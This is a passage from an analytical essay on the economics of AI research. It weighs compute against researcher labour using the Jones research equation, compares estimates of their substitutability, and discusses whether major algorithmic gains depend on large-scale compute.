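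"Internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, so some of that compute supplies programming labour rather than experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on such agents has been doubling roughly every month. Experiments could remain the larger use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates AI research, allocates 35 percent of the leading company's compute to research experiments and 5 to 10 percent to running the AIs.

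### The research equation

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, starting with labour as the only input. With compute added, it reads

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^φ · *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

Some letters change their meaning here. The symbols stand for the following:

- *A* is the level of software efficiency, which was *S* in the threshold arithmetic, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
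- *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or automated. They no longer stand for the chip stock and the software limit.
- *F* combines the two inputs into a single quantity of research effort. How easily labour can replace compute within *F* is the elasticity of substitution, σ.
- λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If it is 0.5, as Riché assumed for AI copies, twice the effort brings only 1.4 times the progress.
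- φ captures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0, a given effort always adds the same amount to *A*, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as *A* grows. A positive φ means that better software helps researchers find more, and a negative φ means that they have already taken the easy ideas. Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find whenever φ is below 1, because constant effort then brings a falling percentage gain.
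- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the research compute while its staff stays the same, and λ is 1. How much faster progress becomes depends on the output elasticity of compute, the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.2, the pace rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.6. If it is 0.5, the factor is 3.2. The pace rises tenfold if compute alone limits progress, and doesn't change if labour alone does. If λ is 0.5 instead, each factor becomes its square root, so 3.2 becomes 1.8.

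The two extreme cases may not hold across the whole increase in compute. If every researcher is waiting for chips, the first doubling of compute may double the pace, but at some point there will be too few researchers to keep all the chips in use. An elasticity measured at today's mix of chips and staff is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a tenfold change in one of them, unless σ is 1.

Researchers can estimate the elasticity of compute from a developer's research budget. If the developer spends that budget as well as possible, its last dollar on chips yields as much research as its last dollar on staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity then equals compute's share of the budget.

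### Why the speed-up fades

Dividing the equation by *A* gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

growth rate = θ · *A*^(φ−1) · *F*^λ.

If φ is below 1, the exponent on *A* is negative, so a higher *A* lowers the growth rate. Extra compute raises *F* and the growth rate jumps, but *A* then rises faster than it otherwise would have, which brings the growth rate back down.

How fast this happens depends on φ. When growth is steady, the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency is λ/(1 − φ) times that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff, experimental compute and software efficiency have each been growing about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1 and is consistent with λ = 1 and φ = 0. That ratio is very uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.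 Tenfold growth would put the ratio near 2 and, if λ is still 1, φ near 0.5.

The table shows a laboratory with φ = 0 and an elasticity of 0.5. Its research compute jumps to ten times what it would otherwise have been and stays at that multiple.

| Years after the rise | Growth rate compared with normal | Software efficiency compared with no rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.4 |
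| 2 | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 3.1 |

After two years the growth rate is nearly back to normal, but the software is almost three times as good as it would have been, and this advantage lasts. The laboratory ends up about a year ahead, because the extra compute raised research effort 3.2-fold, which would otherwise have taken about a year at threefold annual growth. A higher φ would make the advantage larger in efficiency but not in time, because it would speed up software progress even without the extra compute.

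If φ were exactly 1, the extra compute would permanently raise the growth rate, and if φ were above 1, growth would accelerate even with fixed inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 as long as AI isn't doing the research.

Staying ten times ahead in compute is a strong assumption. If the developer would have bought the same chips later anyway, its lead in compute eventually disappears, and its lead in software then fades too. If the laboratory in the table had its extra compute for only one year, its software would be 2.4 times as good at the end of that year, 1.5 times as good a year later and 1.2 times as good the year after. So if takeoff is a decade away, experiments that a developer brings forward today will barely affect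 how much software improvement is left when takeoff starts.

### Using up software improvement or leaving it for later

One version of the objection to early scaling is that extra chips speed up the search for better software. They plausibly do, but before the threshold this favors early scaling, because AI researchers can't discover what human researchers have already found. Faster algorithmic progress uses up part of the software overhang in advance and brings the threshold closer, so by itself it doesn't enlarge the overhang that remains. If training compute keeps growing in the meantime, the remaining overhang shrinks, because reaching the threshold earlier means reaching it with smaller training runs, which requires better software.

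The objection is stronger when the extra chips go into training runs, since those let a project cross a fixed threshold with less efficient software. Early scaling usually increases both training and research compute, so the two effects work against each other. The following example compares them using illustrative numbers. The threshold is a thousand times today's effective compute. Training compute grows fourfold a year, close to its pace since 2010, and research compute and staff each grow threefold a year. As before, λ is 1, φ is 0 and the elasticity is 0.5. Each kind of early scaling raises the relevant compute tenfold today and keeps it at ten times its baseline level.

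| At the threshold | No early scaling | Ten times the training compute | Ten times the research compute | Ten times both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years from today | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Training compute (today = 1) | 47 | 130 | 26 | 75 |
| Research compute (today = 1) | 21 | 7.7 | 130 | 49 |
| Software efficiency (today = 1) | 21 | 7.7 | 39 | 13 |
| Change in software left (orders of magnitude) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

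Compared with no early scaling, extra research compute alone brings the threshold about five months closer and leaves less software progress still to be made, while extra training compute alone leaves more. Adding both also leaves more, but the increase is only about half as large as when all the extra compute goes into training.

The elasticity of compute determines how much of the effect cancels. At an elasticity of 0.2, scaling both training and research compute leaves 0.3 orders of magnitude more software progress undone, not much better than scaling training alone. If compute alone limits research, software at the threshold is 23 times as efficient as today's, slightly better than with no early scaling. Anyone who thinks chips are the main bottleneck in AI research therefore has less reason to worry about cruder software at the threshold.

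Ten times the research compute may not speed up research much if final training runs are also ten times as large and confirmation runs have to grow with them. The result would then be closer to the one in the column for extra training compute alone.

Research compute can still make the later jump sharper, but only if it still matters once AI does the research. A compute bottleneck would then make early scaling look dangerous, although the same bottleneck makes it look harmless before the threshold. In the last column, the project starts takeoff with 49 times today's research compute, compared with 21 times in the first. If AI researchers are then so plentiful that only chips limit them, software's growth rate is proportional to *K*/*A* and starts 3.7 times as high as it would without early scaling. The larger supply of research chips accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the cruder software for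 a factor of 1.6.

A higher growth rate lets AI researchers get through the remaining software improvement sooner, but it does not increase the amount remaining. Extra compute would increase that amount by more than the 0.2 orders of magnitude in the table only if it raised the limit on how good software can get, for example by making scale-dependent algorithms worth using. If AI researchers turn out to need few experiments, the extra research chips will affect the pace of takeoff mainly by running more of those researchers.

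## Can researchers substitute for compute?

The examples in the last section assumed that σ is 1. If σ is lower, a laboratory that scales early soon has more chips than its staff can use well, and AI researchers who arrive after the threshold soon run short of chips. If σ is higher, neither shortage matters much. Economists have tried to estimate σ from AI companies' purchases, but the estimates so far depend on what they count as the compute input.

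### What laboratories buy when chips get cheaper

The price of computing has fallen steeply compared with researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use that change to estimate σ. They assume that a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of chips and staff that gives it the research it wants, and that σ is the same at every mix. The cheapest mix then satisfies

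ln(*K*/*L*) = σ · ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute.

Suppose chips become half as expensive relative to researchers. If σ is 1, the laboratory buys twice as much compute per employee and divides its budget as before. If σ is 0, it buys the same amount per employee and saves the difference. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much per employee, so its spending on compute triples relative to its wage bill. If a laboratory spends a larger share of its budget on chips as they get cheaper, that is a sign that chips and researchers are substitutes.

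Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a company database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and from job adverts and salary websites elsewhere. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace compute quite easily. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for the guesswork in the data.

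But a bigger model may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run as the input, meaning its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs that year. This adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grew with them.

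The two versions compare the same budgets with different prices. Laboratories have been moving their spending from wages to compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, so laboratories were buying more of something that had become cheaper. The second uses the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of full size, which rose because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If chips become ten times cheaper while training runs become a thousand times larger, such an experiment costs a hundred times as much. In this version, laboratories were spending a growing share of their money on something that kept getting more expensive, as people do with things they can't replace.

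Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results with other choices of data. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero in most of their checks, but the raw-compute estimate varied more. With data from 2020 onwards only, it was 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67, too imprecise to show whether it is above or below 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which makes chips and researchers weak complements. The price measure could easily be distorting the estimate. Better software lets the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of an experiment of a given kind has fallen faster than the rental price of a chip. A larger fall in price explains the same shift in spending with a lower σ.

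### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

AI companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments each year. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu used that ratio to estimate research compute for all four firms in every year, including DeepMind in 2014 and DeepSeek in 2024.

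The exact ratio doesn't affect σ as long as it is constant across firms and over time. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a ratio closer to nine to one, but σ would be the same if every firm had always used that ratio. If training runs grew faster than research compute, however, then compute per employee rose less than the figures show, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

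The problem is worse for the near-frontier version. Dividing research compute by training compute now always gives one third, which implies that every firm could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year for a decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. Taken literally, the estimate also conflicts with the firms' hiring. If σ were zero and the number of experiments never changed, firms would have had no reason to hire more researchers. But headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Either the ratio rose, or each experiment came to need more people, or σ isn't zero.

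Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes enormously. That test is weak in this data set because research compute is just training compute divided by three. Any error in the training figures therefore appears on both sides of the equation and can pull the estimate down even if raw compute is the right input.

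Both versions also depend on firms having spent their money well. One commenter on the work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18-fold, although it spends more on chips. If that is even roughly right, spending is a poor guide to what each input contributes. Laboratories may also have moved money into compute because they had learned what large models could do, and the equation would count that shift as substitution even if they would have made it without chips becoming cheaper.

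### How much does compute count today?

Other researchers assume that σ is 1 and estimate the output elasticity of compute. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put it at 0.2. Computing power has doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten. With an elasticity of 0.2, growth in compute alone would make output grow a fifth as fast as compute, which matches these doubling times.

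Douglas and Verstyuk took 0.2 from the US scientific research industry, where about 80 percent of value added goes to payroll, and attributed the remaining 20 percent to capital. They then combined the country's stock of computing power with its number of computer scientists and fitted only the overall level of the curve to the data. Over five decades, the curve tracks papers and patents well, and chess ratings and AI benchmarks less well.

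The benchmarks improved much faster than the model predicts. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, and note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. The compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months over that period. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would then double every two and a half years. This matches the index's growth only if the growing number of AI researchers contributed nothing, yet in the same model a one percent increase in researchers should raise output four times as much as a one percent increase in compute.

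The 0.2 figure probably doesn't carry over to frontier laboratories, which divide their spending very differently from the average research firm. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of a frontier laboratory's research spending, and so use an elasticity of about 0.67. The low end matches OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries.

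Those figures depend on how pay and compute are counted. If salaries are only 40 percent of employees' total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, counting all of that pay lowers compute's share to 36 percent. If OpenAI's research compute instead cost $4.5 billion, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply once final training runs are excluded, the share is 72 percent with total pay and 87 percent with salaries alone. All of these shares are well above 0.2.

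Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to divide the credit for past progress between labour and hardware using researchers' judgment instead of budgets. He estimated algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year, hardware growth at fourfold and labour growth at twofold. He cut the labour figure to 1.6-fold because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. From guesses and some poll questions, he judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. That implies an elasticity of 0.4 for compute, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and leaves 0.6 for labour. Despite its lower elasticity, hardware gets about two-thirds of the credit for the growth in research effort because it grew so much faster than labour.

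Greenblatt's first calculation of what extra labour could do on its own contained a mistake. A commenter showed that the answer depended on measuring time in years, and Greenblatt agreed. With the correction, and with algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, doubling labour on fixed hardware eventually makes software about 1.9 times as efficient. This assumes that researchers with a tenth of the compute would be 2.5 times slower, a guess that nobody has tested. If they would be three times slower, the figure falls to 1.65.

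The table applies the three elasticities to the earlier example of a project that scales both training and research compute tenfold.

| Estimate | Elasticity of compute | Speed-up from ten times the research compute | Extra software left at the threshold (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Douglas and Verstyuk, from payroll in US research firms | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Greenblatt, from guesses and polls | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
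| Ho and Whitfill, from spending at AI laboratories | 0.67 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

Early scaling leaves more software work undone under all three estimates, but the difference is small under the one that most closely matches how AI laboratories spend their money.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Automation could multiply research labour by thousands while the stock of chips stays the same, which would make σ matter a great deal. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a compute shortage would probably not hold back AI researchers until late in such an explosion.

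Davidson uses the same kind of production function as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights on compute and labour:

*F* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and research has a maximum speed. With ρ at −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, the maximum follows in three steps:

1. Measure both inputs in units of today's amounts, so that *K* and *L* are 1 and the pace of research *F* is also 1.
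2. Keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. Because its exponent is negative, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero.
3. Only the compute term remains, and *F* approaches (½)^(−5), which is 2⁵, or 32.

So even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make software improve only 32 times as fast as today. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, as these values from the formula show:

| Research labour (today = 1) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
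| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

The formula treats the two inputs alike, so the table also applies when a laboratory multiplies its chips and keeps the same staff. Ten times the research compute makes research 2.4 to 3.2 times faster across the whole range of σ, so σ hardly matters for early scaling of that size before takeoff. It matters more when AI labour grows a thousandfold or more.

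Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that a software intelligence explosion would soon run out of compute. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six. Davidson had heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to 100. He thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. That puts σ between 0.83 and 1, a range that falls between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates and is at least about two standard errors from each.

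Davidson says the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. That is fair for the first tenfold increase, but by a thousandfold increase the choice already makes a threefold difference to the pace. The choice therefore matters late in the growth of AI labour, though that growth might take very little time.

### Why AI research might differ from a factory

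Much of Davidson's case is that factories are a poor model for AI research. Economists usually measure substitution over short periods, in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Substitution is easier over longer periods, and Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people invent production methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks millions of fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would also have options that a washing machine factory mostly lacks, such as running smaller experiments, stopping the unpromising ones early and optimising every layer of the software.

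The economic estimates are also based on the number of workers, and don't allow for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times. If the manufacturing estimate is right, that speedup would already slightly exceed the ceiling, and superhuman researchers could add nothing further. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but I find it hard to believe that the limit is exactly at the level of the best human researchers.

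Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number doesn't rise if the frontier model grows too. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

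If he is right about the number of experiments, Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio is wrong. His claim about progress is less certain, because Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate of software progress quite weak.

Davidson also thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, and he accepts that a sceptic could insist that the maximum speed-up is low. His last argument is that AI can improve by several routes, including better data and scaffolding, and a software intelligence explosion needs only one that doesn't require much compute.

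Even so, he was not confident. In the Forethought essay, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Compute per researcher has already changed enormously

One commenter on Davidson's essay thought even Davidson gave too much credit to the idea of a low ceiling. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by three or four. If chips and researchers were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless.

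Davidson's formula shows how strong this argument is. If ρ is −0.4 and compute and labour count equally today, then in 2012, with 10⁸ times less compute and 10³ times less labour, compute's elasticity would have been 0.99 and labour's 0.01. Doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up research by less than one percent. With ρ at −0.2, the speedup would have been about 6 percent. Both figures are hard to believe, because a few people with modest hardware made so much progress in that period. The model also implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has grown.

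Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple version of the model, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed little and may have fallen somewhat. He guessed that research labour, after allowing for falling average quality and duplicated effort, had grown only about tenfold in a decade. If the two inputs counted equally at the start and ρ is −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour takes compute's elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.7. Compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers would still be useful, which Davidson thought was roughly realistic. Companies would also have to spend ever more on chips just to keep the number of experiments from falling, as they have done.

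The commenter had another argument, which Davidson considered the strongest against the near-frontier version. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose employees thought ten times more slowly and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson replied that researchers at real laboratories keep asking for more compute, which suggests that experiments already limit them, and that the slow company might have no use for more compute. But he didn't fully believe this reply, because even the slow company could use extra chips to search automatically through many designs.

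### Surveys and trials

Whitfill and Wu's 2025 findings are inconclusive, according to the September 2026 paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models automated AI research but leaves out experimental compute. It cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that such compute strongly complements research labour and could hold back progress.

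Some newer surveys cover how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold among technical workers surveyed by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and of roughly fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. These figures don't measure σ, because they don't compare what the same people could do with different amounts of compute.

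A trial could make that comparison directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also want tests of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few organisations have enough compute to do this at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary both labour and compute across their teams. They admit that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost.

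Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate other elasticities, but probably not σ. If compute and labour count equally today, doubling the researchers speeds up research 1.38-fold when σ is 0.71, 1.41-fold when it is 1, and 1.47-fold when it is 2.58. No manager can judge progress that finely. With a hundred times the researchers, the speedups would be 3.9-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold. These are far enough apart to distinguish the cases, but no manager has experienced such an increase.

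## Do the largest algorithmic gains need large scale?

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because one counts only experiments close in size to a final training run. Whether researchers need such experiments depends on how they find better algorithms. The compute needed to discover a method can differ greatly from the compute needed to benefit from it, but arguments on this subject often conflate the two. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much compute as one modern chip supplies in a day, and its advantage over older designs seems to have grown with every larger model since.

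### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the efficiency gain from a new training method as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), whereas most estimates treat it as a fixed multiple. The new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match the old method's performance with *C* operations.

They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured the loss, or error in predicting text. They put the floor that no model can get below at 1.9. Above it, the loss followed

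loss − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α),

with α at 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Ten times the compute therefore cuts a transformer's remaining loss by 19 percent and an LSTM's by 14 percent. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more. The transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, when the transformer came out, it is about 77-fold.

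For most other changes, the gain depended much less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017, such as better ways of encoding the position of each word. The older recipe was slightly less efficient, but its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain at small scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

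The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favored larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Following the older rule wastes little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the waste grows steadily beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, and it is unclear how many developers followed either rule.

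### How much of past progress depended on scale?

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating their own curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

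| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the explained gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes together are worth only about a factor of 20. Someone who trained small models throughout this period saw much less progress than the leading laboratories did.

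The true share could be even higher. Mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word, appears among the scale-independent changes with a constant twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that both found the gain keeps growing with compute, though they disagree on its size. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

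The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the headline figure is for a scale about five orders of magnitude larger. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ held fixed, the total would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it in either case. A harder problem is that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, and then the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly.

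Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each stage from 2019 to 2025, trained many combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These gains also overlap, since the newest recipe and text together beat the 2019 pair by only about fifteenfold, when multiplying the two gains would give about 44-fold.

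This shows that small models have improved a good deal without large compute, mostly through better training text. It doesn't conflict with the 88 percent, because the comparison starts with the 2019 recipe for GPT-2, which already included the largest scale-dependent change, the transformer.

Some gains also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. A large model has room for a lot of mediocre text, and if the developer filters too strictly, the model runs out of new text and has to train on the same text again. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering falls as compute rises, until it is best not to filter at all. Part of the twelvefold gain might therefore disappear at the frontier.

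There are no comparable measurements for the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends strongly on scale. This training rewards a model for right answers, so a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. That is a good reason to expect a minimum size, but we can infer little from it about how the gain changes above that size.

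### The choice of baseline

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute than the year before, and changes nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against LSTMs, its algorithms would seem to improve by 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the gain would be 2 every year, and progress would be zero. (If Forethought is right about mixture-of-experts, the second measure would show some growth too.)

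Both measurements are correct, but the first could easily mislead someone who wants to know how much researchers are still discovering, because growth in software efficiency can come entirely from buying more chips if the baseline is old enough.

Computer chess is an older example. In an online discussion of takeoff, one participant compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, from about two decades later. Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used, while later hardware would have cut the cost of Fritz's compute to less than a thousandth. By that measure, hardware improved much more than software.

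But software looks indispensable if the target is the playing strength of 2015. A fixed chess program gains less from each successive doubling of compute, so no practical amount of hardware would have brought Fritz up to that level. The participant chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that compute spent on developing the engine would not distort the result.

A software overhang has the same ambiguity. A chess project that suddenly received twenty years of software progress in 1995 could have matched the champion with a fiftieth of the compute. With all its compute, it would have played at a level its rivals couldn't have reached by buying more compute. Similarly, the gain from better AI software could look modest at the takeoff threshold and very large at later capabilities.

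### How much compute does it take to find a method?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue that large gains and large compute go together. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at large scale but helps little or does harm at small scale. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, and class both as compute-dependent. The best compute-independent method they reviewed has a gain of 1.7.

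They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, two compute-dependent methods had gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where anything below 1 is a loss. In the larger one, the gains were 0.96 and 0.93. The team takes this as a sign that the benefits emerge with scale.

That evidence is weak because the models differ only about twofold in size and neither method showed a gain in either model. The figures are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition. The combined gain from three other methods, described as compute-independent, fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, which is too large a drop to fit that description.

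Henry Josephson, a member of the team, made claims that went beyond the experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he wrote that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and concluded that a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem. He attributed perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain from algorithms to compute-dependent methods.

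A reply to Josephson accepted that the best methods gain value with scale but rejected the claim that developing them requires large scale. It focused on three of the team's compute-dependent advances: the transformer, mixture-of-experts, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The final runs in the original papers used only about 10¹⁹ operations, and the researchers had probably noticed the benefit with 5 to 100 times less compute. A frontier training run in early 2026 uses around a hundred million times as many operations as those final runs.

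The critic's main point was that researchers need to be able to tell from small runs that a method will work in large ones, even if it doesn't work equally well at every size. Sometimes they hardly need to train anything. For example, simple arithmetic shows how much memory multi-query attention saves in a large model. The team measured its effect on loss, which it was never meant to improve.

Gundlach and colleagues' measurements support the critic on the transformer. The transformer's advantage was already close to eightfold at about 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 performs in a second or two, so anyone who ran a fair comparison at that size would have noticed it. Sanderson and colleagues also accept, in the current version of their paper, that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

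The critic conceded that three large, famous advances are an unrepresentative sample, because large gains are the easiest to spot, and that the methods laboratories keep secret today may be much harder to predict from small runs. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. But extending the curve of one chosen recipe is easier than picking the best of a hundred candidates whose curves may cross.

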